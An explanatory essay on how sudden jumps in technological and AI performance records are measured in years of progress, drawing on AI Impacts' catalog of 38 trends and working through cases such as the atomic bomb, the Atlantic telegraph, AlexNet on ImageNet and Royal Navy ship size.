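# Counting sudden jumps in AI performance records and tracing them to new methods

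## What counts as a jump, and how it is measured in years

A discontinuity in AI progress is a result that arrives much earlier than expected from past progress. Researchers look for discontinuities in the histories of test scores, game ratings and solving times, and they often state the size of one in years. A discontinuity of twenty years is a result that came twenty years earlier than it would have at the field's previous pace. The method comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group wrote for a study of sudden advances in the history of technology, from ships to explosives. The calculation is simple, but the person doing it has to choose a metric, a set of records and an earlier trend.

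### Benchmarks, records, ratings and compute

A benchmark is a fixed test with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems built years apart. Each benchmark can distinguish systems only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. They also note that the far later models o1 and o3 would both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reasoning. A benchmark is saturated when scores bunch up near the ceiling and no longer separate systems. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, so most benchmark histories are short.

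A record, also called the state of the art, is the best result known at a given date. Only a result that beats every earlier one enters the history. Where the data are vague, AI Impacts cautiously uses the lowest value and the latest date. For example, if the best machine of 1909 managed between 10 and 12 units, the history shows 10, and if an advance came sometime between 2010 and 2015, the history shows it in 2015.

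Games have no natural score out of 100, so their records are usually Elo ratings, which are computed from game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will fare against each other. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to win about 76% of the available points. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. A record can rise because someone found a better method or because someone ran the old method with more compute, and the record alone doesn't show which.

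### Converting a gain into years

The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the prior trend would have needed to make the same gain, minus the years that really passed:

$$\text{size} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{prior yearly rate}} - \text{years elapsed since the last value}$$

In an example from AI Impacts, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

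The size of a discontinuity in years depends heavily on the prior rate of progress, because the leap is divided by that rate. If the field had been progressing at 20 units a year, the same leap from 600 to 800 would have been worth ten years of progress, and the discontinuity would have shrunk to five years. A large number of years can therefore mean that the new result was extraordinary, or that there had been little progress before it.

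Subtracting the elapsed years prevents a gain that only catches up with the earlier trend from counting as a jump. If a record that normally rises 2 units a year stands still for a century and then rises 200 units at once, the gain equals 100 years of progress at the usual rate. Subtracting the 100 years that passed leaves zero. If the earlier trend was exponential, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values, because steady percentage growth is a straight line on a log scale.

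The formula also fails at the start of a metric's history. A first result has no earlier trend to compare it with, and a metric that has always been zero has a prior rate of zero, so any progress equals infinitely many years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of these scooters went from zero to one, a larger increase than in all previous history. AI Impacts treats such jumps separately because every metric that starts at zero has one, and they are little evidence of how an ongoing line of progress behaves.

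### Moderate, large and robust

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. The 95-year example is therefore moderate, but a final value of 810 units would have made it large. The thresholds are arbitrary round numbers, so a discontinuity just over 100 years is not different in kind from one just under it.

They are also hard to meet in young fields. Suppose the record on a test marked out of 100 has climbed from 0 to 10 in five years, or 2 points a year. If a system gets a perfect score the following year, it gains 90 points, which is 45 years of progress at the old rate. Since one year has passed, the discontinuity is 44 years. No system could produce a large discontinuity on that test, because scores stop at 100. Ship tonnage and explosive power have no such ceiling. Finding no 100-year jumps on a bounded benchmark with a short record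 is therefore weaker evidence of smooth progress than finding none in a long record of a physical quantity.

The formula will also produce a number from very poor data. If the earlier points are few or scattered, a new point may be a century off the best-guess line without being surprising. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge whether each discontinuity lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the prior trend, and called those that did robust discontinuities. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives two Egyptian pyramids as examples. The tallest human structures had grown from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years when the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, and Grace judged that jump robust. The Meidum Pyramid, which followed soon after, was another large discontinuity by the formula, but Grace did not count it as robust because it was no longer clear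 what trend to expect after Djoser.

Robustness is a judgement about the trend and is separate from the size of the jump. AI Impacts' catalog, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), lists 39 large discontinuities, of which only 14 are robust.

### A jump in level and a change of slope

A record can depart from its old trend by jumping once and then rising at the old rate, or by rising faster from then on without a jump. The second is a change of slope. In the invented figures below, a record stands at 118 in year 9 and has been rising by 2 units a year.

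| Year | Old trend continues | Jump in level | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| 10 | 120 | 160 | 120 |
| 11 | 122 | 162 | 130 |
| 15 | 130 | 170 | 170 |
| 20 | 140 | 180 | 220 |

The jump in year 10 is a gain of 42 units, which would have taken 21 years at the old rate. It took one year, so the formula gives a discontinuity of 20 years. Ten years later, the record is still 20 years ahead of the old trend. In the last column, progress speeds up from 2 units a year to 10. Each year's gain then equals five years of progress at the old rate, a discontinuity of four years, which is too small to count. By year 20, this record is 40 years ahead of the old trend, twice as far as the record with the jump.

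Sparse data can make a change in slope look like a jump. If the same faster-growing record had data only for years 10, 15 and 20, the gain by year 15 would be 50 units, or 25 years of progress in five, and the formula would give a moderate discontinuity of 20 years.

Both patterns occur in the historical record. Around the time the first jet-propelled cars appeared, growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it measured against a straight line through all the records. Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, showed both patterns. One compound discovered in 1987 raised the highest known working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and at about the same time the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. This combination seems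 common. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends in the catalog, and 14 of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

Recent AI progress has the same mixture of a jump and a steeper trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted one straight line to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and another to other models. On three of its four measures, the two lines predicted later results best, and the reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear from the data how much of the gain to call a jump.

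A purer change of slope appears in OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict a fixed set of held-out computer code, where lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that this measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Models on the new trend line move about six years further ahead of the old trend each year. The formula would give a ten-year discontinuity only if two successive models were more than a year and a half apart, so someone who counted only jumps could easily miss this change.

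### Why people count

Counting jumps grew out of a disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive abruptly. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes two positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that an AI which rewrites its own algorithms should either stall quickly or improve explosively, and that anything in between was unlikely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects very fast but continuous growth, with very powerful AI arriving before incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. According to the essay, the two camps largely agree that progress will be very rapid once AI matches human ability, but disagree about how it will go before then.

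AI Impacts argues that a discontinuity would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage, and more likely that a single deployment would matter enormously. A sudden jump would also leave less time to notice problems in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

Past records give a base rate for jumps, meaning how often they happen in technologies we know nothing special about. If large jumps are rare everywhere, anyone who predicts one for AI needs a specific reason. The essay finds two circumstances that have produced jumps before. One is neglect. Few people were working on powered flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. The other is a physical threshold, as in a nuclear chain reaction, which does not run at all until every piece is in place. AI is hardly neglected, since people expect it to be hugely valuable, so the dispute is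 about whether intelligence has a similar threshold. The base rate can't settle that question, but we can use it to judge how strong the argument for a threshold needs to be.

The base rate is rough. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound. The group found none of the arguments that AI would be an exception convincing, though it regards the question as open. It said that at least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a metric people had already been trying to improve, would shift its view. That is a reason to check AI's own records as well as those of ships and bridges.

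Companies have since tied commitments to departures from trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the safety policies of three leading AI companies, includes a threshold for a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This threshold requires a change in slope, so a one-off jump would not meet it.

### What made the record jump

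Some jumps come from an imported technique, meaning a method that had already succeeded in another domain. For example, telegraphs were already working on land while messages between New York and London still went by ship and took over a week. When the first Atlantic cable opened in 1858, the record for sending a short message across the ocean jumped.

Aircraft broke the record for crossing the Atlantic in the same way. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to fly far enough to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could not fly that far, and aeroplanes got faster for sixteen more years before one crossed without stopping in 1919, at about four times the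 speed of the best liner. The Atlantic record would have jumped even if aeroplanes had improved quite gradually. Someone watching both their speed and their range could have foreseen the jump. The first nuclear weapons were much harder to foresee, because they drew on a physical process that scientists had only recently discovered.

Dates and values are enough to count how often records jump, but explaining the jumps requires knowing what the record-setters did differently and what had already worked elsewhere.

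A dispute from November 2026 concerns whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Progress must be running at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing that research, rather than from more compute or other inputs. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold after reading *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator with unusual access to the company.

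The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a page of short posts called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025 but questions the cause. OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in much the same way in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI coding assistants then. Anthropic might have sped up because it adopted the same training method a year later. A method borrowed from a rival in the same field is not quite an imported technique, but it creates the same difficulty. Either AI coding assistants or the borrowed method could explain a doubling of the slope, but only one of these explanations satisfies the policy's second condition.

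## The AI Impacts catalog of 38 trends

The thresholds of ten and a hundred years come from a catalog of technological trends that AI Impacts built between 2015 and 2020. Very little of the catalog is about AI.

### How AI Impacts built the catalog

The project started with very few examples, the obvious one being the atomic bomb. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, noted that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as effective. By the summer of 2015 the group knew of one more good case, high-temperature superconductors. AI Impacts (2015) offered a bounty of $50 to $500 for each additional good example, with about $500 for anything as striking as nuclear weapons. The ideal example showed more than 20 times the normal annual progress, in under a year, on a metric covering a broad category of things.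 The offer closed in November 2016.

The group collected roughly ninety suggestions, many of them through the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and personal contacts. Researchers found others by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt shapes. They didn't finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions, often because nobody could find the data. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, Grace explained that showing a jump is hard because it requires records from just before the jump, and sometimes a supposed leap turns out to follow things that were almost as good but that nobody wrote down.

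To plot a suggestion such as "the cotton gin", the researchers had to pick a metric. AI Impacts lists eight candidates for cotton gins alone, including the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the number of injured workers. The researchers preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data they could find. They left out metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because jumps in these are easy to find and uninformative.

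For each metric, a researcher entered the records in a spreadsheet and reassessed the earlier trend at every new point. AI Impacts sometimes had to use a proxy. It had no long series for the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, with the trend in the Royal Navy's largest warships. Three years earlier, the largest ship of any kind was only about 4% larger than the largest of those warships, so the overall trend could not have been much steeper than the naval one. On that basis, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend.

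A master spreadsheet lists all the jumps. Grace judged which of them were robust, so that label depends largely on one person's reading of the data. Several people had contributed over the years using somewhat different methods, and in 2019 the group revised the case studies to make them more consistent. By 2020, Grace had corrected enough mistakes to assume that others remained, but would have been surprised if more checking changed the list of large robust jumps by more than three entries.

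### Trends, discontinuities and events

The catalog, which AI Impacts (2015) last updated in March 2021, contains 21 case studies. Each covers one area of technology, such as the height of structures, and may include several trends. A trend is the history of one metric. A discontinuity is a point on one trend that came at least ten years early. An event is what happened in the world to produce that point, and one event can produce discontinuities in several trends.

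| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Events that produced them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

Ten events produced 14 large robust discontinuities because three of the events count more than once. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times because AI Impacts tracked three trends in structure height that coincided in the ancient world. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for two measures of ship size. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic also counts twice, for passenger speed and military payload speed.

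Adding near-duplicate metrics could raise the number of discontinuities, so Grace considers the number of events more interesting and thinks the number of discontinuities is more meaningful as a fraction of the trends examined. Of the 88 discontinuities, 46 come from just eight trends, all about the size of ships or the height of structures.

Grace's April 2020 announcement gives slightly different totals. It opens with 37 trends and closes with 38, and the first figure looks like a leftover from an earlier count. It also classifies events, whereas the catalog's table classifies discontinuities. Of the 63 events, ten produced large robust discontinuities and five produced only moderate robust ones. The other 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to be remarkable. The catalog combines the last two groups as 53 smaller or less robust events. An earlier version of the catalog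 had only 68 discontinuities, 37 of them large, so most of the later additions were moderate.

Large robust discontinuities account for 14% of the progress in a trend on average, although AI Impacts found that they make up only 1.4% of new data points. The average includes trends with no such jump, and among trends with at least one, the share is 38%. So if we pick a level of performance at random, there is about a 14% chance that the trend passed it during a large robust jump. The chance that a trend makes such a jump in any given year is only about 0.1%.

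The yearly rate is the figure needed to estimate whether AI will make a large jump next year. Estimating whether AI will pass human level during a large jump requires the share of progress that came from such jumps, which is 140 times higher. AI Impacts calls the base rate of large discontinuities low in its discussion of human-level AI, but the 14% share seems more relevant there because the discussion is about a particular level of performance. Grace wrote in 2020 that large jumps had turned out to be more common than expected, though still not that common.

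### The atomic bomb and the Atlantic telegraph

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by the kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, dated to the year 800 in the data, scores about 0.5, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 scores about 1.85. That is a little under two doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 605 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 scores about 4,500, more than eleven doublings above the best of 1942. At the old rate, those doublings would have taken about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts rounds to seven thousand. The group also estimated the earlier trend in other ways, and the jump always equaled at least three thousand years of progress.

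The group thinks the jump came from the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and doubts that the chain reaction was directly responsible. This matters because AI is often compared to nuclear weapons. Grace pointed out in 2015 that people who make this comparison usually have in mind a nuclear pile that goes suddenly from inert to extremely reactive as someone adds material, which is a different discontinuity from the jump in explosive power. The bomb did not clearly make explosions cheaper. Early bombs cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars and excluding most development costs, while TNT cost about $10,000 a ton.

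The telegraph produced two large jumps in eight years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the average speed, in knots, at which a 140-character message could cross the ocean. The record for steamships had risen from about 11 knots in 1841 to 14 in 1856, or roughly 0.21 knots a year. The first cable, in 1858, took more than sixteen hours to transmit a message from the Queen and failed after six weeks, but it could carry a short message at the equivalent of about 455 knots. That gain of 441 knots equaled about 2,085 years of progress at the steamship rate.

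The cable of 1866 was nearly 80 times as fast as the first one, but its discontinuity was smaller, at 1,335 years, because the first cable had become part of the trend and raised the average improvement since 1841 from 0.21 to about 26 knots a year. After one very large jump, a later gain must be far bigger to equal the same number of years of progress. The figure for the first cable rests on only 15 years of steamship records, because AI Impacts considered its data for 1493 to 1841 too incomplete.

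Many famous inventions caused little or no discontinuity in these trends. Penicillin produced none in American syphilis cases or deaths, partly because the previous drug already worked, though its side effects were so bad that many patients avoided it. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, and Grace told AXRP that American cotton production was already rising rapidly before the gin arrived. Eighteen of the 38 trends, including three measures of particle accelerators, contain no jump of ten years or more.

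### Two AI trends out of 38

Both of the catalog's AI trends are among those 18. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the Elo rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. It singles out only one jump, of four years, in 2008. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examines a single result, that of the neural network AlexNet in the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual picture-labelling contest. AlexNet came three to six years early, depending on how one measures error. Neither trend includes language models.

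It would be easy to conclude from this that AI progress is smooth, but two trends are very few, as Grace acknowledged. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all AI trends contains a discontinuity of at least ten years, and treat chess and image recognition as two independent draws from those trends. The chance that neither contains one is (1 − *p*)². To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, we set that chance to 5%:

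$$(1-p)^2 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.78$$

So even if 78% of AI trends contained such a jump, a sample of two would still come up empty one time in twenty. The bound falls slowly as the sample grows:

| AI trends examined, none with a jump | 95% upper bound on the share that jump |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The rest of the catalog also shows how weak the result is. If we drew two of the 38 trends at random, there would be a 22% chance that neither contained a discontinuity and a 46% chance that neither contained a large robust one. The two AI entries are therefore compatible with AI being as jumpy as the other trends AI Impacts examined.

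The two empty trends are still some evidence. Someone who initially considered every value of *p* equally likely would have an average estimate of 50%, and the two empty trends would lower it to 25%. AI Impacts also tended to choose trends that people suspected contained jumps, so an empty one is slightly more informative than an empty trend picked at random. But the calculation assumes that each trend could have shown a ten-year jump if AI had made one, which is doubtful for image recognition.

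### Whether ten years is the right threshold for AI

Measured by plain error rate, AlexNet could not have been a ten-year discontinuity even with a perfect score. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* gives the best error rate that year as 28.2%. The best rate in 2011 was about 25.8%, an improvement of 2.4 points. Labelling every picture correctly in 2012 would have gained another 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves a discontinuity of 9.75 years. The logarithm of the error rate has no such limit, but on that scale AlexNet would have needed an error rate below about 10% to count, and it got 16.4%.

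The ten-year threshold, like the 100-year one, is hard to reach on any test with a maximum score. If the record has risen steadily from 0 to 50 out of 100, a perfect score the next year is ten years ahead of the trend only if the rise to 50 took at least eleven years. Few AI benchmarks last that long before they saturate.

Chess is a much fairer test because the Swedish list covers 34 years and Elo ratings have no fixed maximum. But if only chess could have shown a ten-year jump, the sample shrinks from two trends to one, and the upper bound rises from 78% to 95%.

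Ten years also represents very different amounts of progress in different parts of AI. According to figures discussed on AXRP, programs took about 30 years to go from beginner to top human at chess, but only about three to go from beginner to superhuman on ImageNet. Grace cautioned that the ImageNet figure is vague because good measurements of human performance are scarce. If these figures are right, a ten-year jump in chess would cover a third of the human range, but a program could go from beginner to superhuman on ImageNet in a single jump and still fall well short of a moderate discontinuity, because that jump would equal only about three years of progress.

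If the threshold were lowered to three years, both AI trends would contain a discontinuity instead of neither, and the calculation that gave an upper bound of 78% would give a lower bound of 22%. But AI Impacts did not systematically count three-year jumps in the other 36 trends, so there would be no base rate to compare with. Small jumps are also much easier to produce by accident, from a missing record or a slow year just before.

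Another option is to divide the size of each jump by the length of the trend before it. The ratio is about six for the atomic bomb, nearly two for the 1987 superconductor jump, and about one sixth for the 2008 chess jump. AlexNet's ratio is between three and six, close to the atomic bomb's, but only because its earlier trend consists of two contests held a year apart, and no choice of threshold can correct for a trend that short.

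## Estimating the earlier trend from a few points

With only two contests before AlexNet, a small change in either result changes the size of its jump a lot.

### AlexNet's jump, worked three ways

Entrants to the ImageNet contest had to name the main object in each photograph from a list of a thousand categories. They could make five guesses, and an answer was wrong only if all five missed. The winning error rates from 2010 to 2012 were 28.2%, 25.8% and AlexNet's 16.4%, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. On the plain error rate, the calculation is:

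$$\frac{25.8-16.4}{28.2-25.8} - 1 = \frac{9.4}{2.4} - 1 \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with its reciprocal, and rounded the three answers to 3, 4 and 6 years.

| Measure | Progress 2010–11 | Progress 2011–12 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 years |
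| 1 / error rate | 0.330 | 2.222 | 5.7 years |

AI Impacts finds the second and third measures more plausible, because going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%, yet the plain error rate counts both as a gain of one point. The contest results can't help us choose between the measures, because two points always lie on a straight line, whichever measure we plot. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

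Extended by one year, the three curves predict similar error rates for 2012 (23.4%, 23.6% and 23.8%), and AlexNet beat all three by about seven points. The curves differ more in when they reach AlexNet's 16.4%. The straight line gets there almost four years after the 2011 contest, the logarithmic curve after five years and the reciprocal curve after nearly seven. It is much safer to say that AlexNet was seven points better than expected than to say it was three or six years early, because an estimate in years requires following a curve far beyond the data, where most of the disagreement arises.

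### What one result can do

Let *r* be the fall in the error rate from 2010 to 2011. The total fall from 2010 to 2012 was 11.8 points, so AlexNet's gain was 11.8 − *r*, and the size of the jump in years simplifies to:

$$\frac{11.8-r}{r} - 1 = \frac{11.8}{r} - 2$$

The 2011 result affects this twice. If it had been worse, AlexNet would have had a bigger lead over it, and the earlier rate of progress would also have looked slower. As *r* approaches zero, the jump grows without limit. Here is what happens if only the 2011 result changes:

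| Best error in 2011 | Plain error rate | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0% | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 27.0% | 7.8 years | 10.5 years | 14.2 years |
| 28.0% | 57 years | 74 years | 99 years |

AlexNet's error is 16.4% in every row. With a 2011 error of 27%, AlexNet would have been a moderate discontinuity on two of the three measures, and with 28% it would have been just short of a large discontinuity on the third.

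Changes of this size could easily have happened. Only four teams entered in 2011. A team from the Xerox Research Centre Europe won, and the next best error rate was 31.0%, worse than the 2010 record. If Xerox had not entered, 2011 would have produced no record. AlexNet would then have had only one earlier record, and AI Impacts does not measure a jump with fewer than two.

The 2010 record depended just as much on a single entry. A team led by NEC Labs America won with an error rate of 28.2%, and Xerox came second with 33.6%. Without NEC's entry, the record would have fallen by 7.8 points in a year, from 33.6% to 25.8%. AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points would then have put it about ten weeks ahead of the trend.

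In both 2010 and 2011, the winner led the runner-up by more than five points, over twice the 2.4 points by which the record improved between those years. That improvement therefore depends heavily on which teams entered. In 2012, AlexNet led the runner-up by 9.8 points, nearly double the winning margins of the previous two years. This comparison doesn't require estimating a trend and uses the same test for both systems, so it is better evidence that AlexNet was unusual than any of the estimates in years of progress.

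### Changes in the test and luck with the images

The organisers also changed the test between contests. In 2011 they replaced 321 of the thousand categories, removing some, such as "New Zealand beach", whose location in a picture was hard to mark. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues still treat the years as comparable because the number of categories and images stayed about the same. That is reasonable for the fall they measure, from 28.2% to 6.7% over five contests, because a one-point change in difficulty would barely affect it. But the same change would be a large part of a 2.4-point difference.

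The 2012 test may have been harder than the 2011 test. Xerox entered again, this time with the French institute INRIA, and its error rate rose from 25.8% to 27.1%, even though the team's note on ImageNet's 2012 results page reports an improvement of roughly 2% over the previous year's training method. The two entries may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. If the test did get harder, 9.4 points understates AlexNet's gain.

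A better check is to use one test throughout. The AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares three methods on the 2010 test images. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, a later method had 25.7%, and a network like the 2012 winner had 17.0%. If we date these to 2010, 2011 and 2012, the jump is 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years, depending on the measure. Since all three methods were tested on the same images, changing categories clearly did not create the jump.

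The choice of test images adds much less uncertainty. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated its effect by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test images and rescoring the entries. The 99.9% interval for the 2012 runner-up's error rate ran from 25.7% to 26.7%. If this were the only source of error, the 95% range for AlexNet's jump on the plain error rate would be about 2.3 to 3.7 years.

Suppose that the choice of entrants and changes to the test could have moved each year's best score by one point in either direction. If the 2010 and 2011 error rates were as close together as this allows, at 27.2% and 26.8%, the jump would equal 25 years of progress at the earlier rate. If they were as far apart as possible, at 29.2% and 24.8%, it would equal less than one year.

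A longer history would reduce the effect of these errors. If the record had fallen by 2.4 points a year for ten years before AlexNet, a 2011 error rate of 27% instead of 25.8% would have lowered the average rate of decline only from 2.4 to 2.28 points a year. The jump would have grown from 2.9 years to 3.6, compared with 7.8 in the real two-year history.

### The other AlexNet figure

Many accounts give AlexNet's error rate as 15.3%, but AI Impacts uses 16.4% to measure the jump. Both figures are correct, because the University of Toronto team that built AlexNet submitted two main results in 2012. They got 16.4% with only the training images that the organisers supplied and 15.3% with extra images from a larger ImageNet release. AI Impacts uses the 15.3% figure in its study of how long AI took to pass human performance on the same contest.

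With the 15.3% error rate, the jump becomes 3.4, 4.9 or 7.1 years on the three measures. The extra training data adds between half a year and a year and a half, but AlexNet still falls below the ten-year threshold. For comparing methods, 16.4% is the better choice because 15.3% also includes the gain from more data. Russakovsky and colleagues use only the results from supplied data when they compare winners across the years.

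### Rules for fitting a trend

Most trends in the AI Impacts catalog have more than two earlier points. AI Impacts calculates the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the period it considers relevant, rather than fitting a line to all the points. A researcher chooses the period and decides whether progress looks linear or exponential.

The choice of period can matter more than the method of averaging. Suppose a record stands at 50, 60, 61, 62 and 63 in five successive years, and then reaches 94. The average rate between the first and fifth years is 3.25 a year, which makes the jump 8.5 years, too small to count. A least-squares line through all five points has a slope of 2.8, which makes the jump just over ten years. If the researcher thinks the modern trend began in the second year, the rate is 1 a year and the jump is 30 years.

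For example, the land speed record had no ten-year jump when measured against a single straight line. When AI Impacts treated the same records as several successive linear trends, it found four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Progress had been slow just before the jet cars, so they look more sudden compared with the recent trend than with the long-run average.

The group treats a trend as linear if it does not curve upwards, and does not usually search for curves that fit better. In unclear cases it leans towards exponential, which makes jumps in a rising quantity smaller. If a record doubled from 100 to 200 over fifty years and then reached 800 the next year, the jump is 299 years on a linear trend. On an exponential trend, two more doublings should take a hundred years, so the jump is 99 years and no longer large. For falling error rates, assuming an exponential trend has the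 opposite effect, because improvements are expected to shrink over time and a big one looks more surprising, as it did for AlexNet.

AI Impacts does not assume a new, faster trend after one jump, but generally does after two in a row, so the third fast result is the first it compares with the new trend. If a record climbs from 0 to 100 over fifty years and then gains 40 every year, the first gain of 40 is a discontinuity of 19 years. Under this rule, the second also counts, at about 14 years, but the third does not. Accepting the faster trend after the first jump would give one discontinuity, while continuing to average over the whole history would give three.

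Waiting for a second jump is sensible for forecasting, since one fast year may be a fluke. But it means a single lasting change of slope can be counted as two jumps.

### Seventeen jumps in ship size

The choice of curve matters most in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, which tracks the largest class of Royal Navy battleship from 1637 to 1876. The group treated growth as linear until about 1800 and exponential afterwards, and found eleven moderate discontinuities in tonnage (a measure of carrying capacity) and six in displacement (the ship's weight). These make up almost a fifth of the 88 discontinuities in its catalog. The group found none when it used a hyperbolic curve instead.

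The hyperbola for tonnage has the form

$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \times \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

where *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data. The quantity in the denominator falls steadily to zero, which it reaches in about 1869, and at that point the curve predicts an infinitely large ship. For the tonnage to double, the denominator must shrink to an eighth of its value, so every doubling uses up seven eighths of the time that is left.

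The records follow this pattern surprisingly well. In 1795, 74 years before the end of the curve, the largest battleship was the *Ville de Paris*, at 2,351 tons. From there, the curve implies a doubling by about 1860 and another by 1868. The actual record was 4,116 tons in 1859 and 6,039 in 1860, and the *Inflexible* reached 8,946 in 1867. This match shows why an exponential trend kept being too low, but it is not a successful forecast, because AI Impacts fitted the curve to these same ships.

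Some of the discontinuities disappear automatically because, under the hyperbolic trend, ships of every size are expected by 1869. A ship built in 1860 can therefore be at most nine years early. The ironclad *Warrior* of 1860 was 77 years ahead of the exponential trend but nine years ahead of the hyperbola, about the most it could be. Seven of the seventeen discontinuities date from 1859 or later, when a ten-year jump ahead of the hyperbola is almost impossible.

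The other ten support the hyperbola more strongly. AI Impacts looked briefly at the *Ville de Paris*, the *Hibernia* and the *Queen*, which were 31, 25 and 41 years ahead on tonnage, and found no dramatically new technology in any of them. We would expect this if ships were growing along an accelerating curve and these were ordinary steps on it. *Warrior* is different because it was one of the first two warships with both armour plating and an iron hull, and iron plausibly allowed a sudden increase in size.

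AI Impacts knows of no reason why ship size should grow hyperbolically, and the hyperbola must have stopped fitting soon after the data end. We should therefore be cautious about both counts. Seventeen is probably too many, because some of those jumps seem to come from fitting the wrong curve to a smooth trend. Zero is also a poor estimate, because a curve that is about to reach infinity will soon predict ships of any size, so almost no ship can be far ahead of it. By tonnage, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, which was the maximum for any ship launched in 1858, however big.

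### Remedies for a short history

The simplest remedy is to give a range. For AlexNet, the two contest results and the comparison on the 2010 images give a jump of 2.5 to 7.1 years across the three measures. That range doesn't account for who entered, which could extend it in both directions. The lower end is more trustworthy. If the data are consistent with no earlier progress, the jump in years has no upper limit, and a researcher can give only a minimum.

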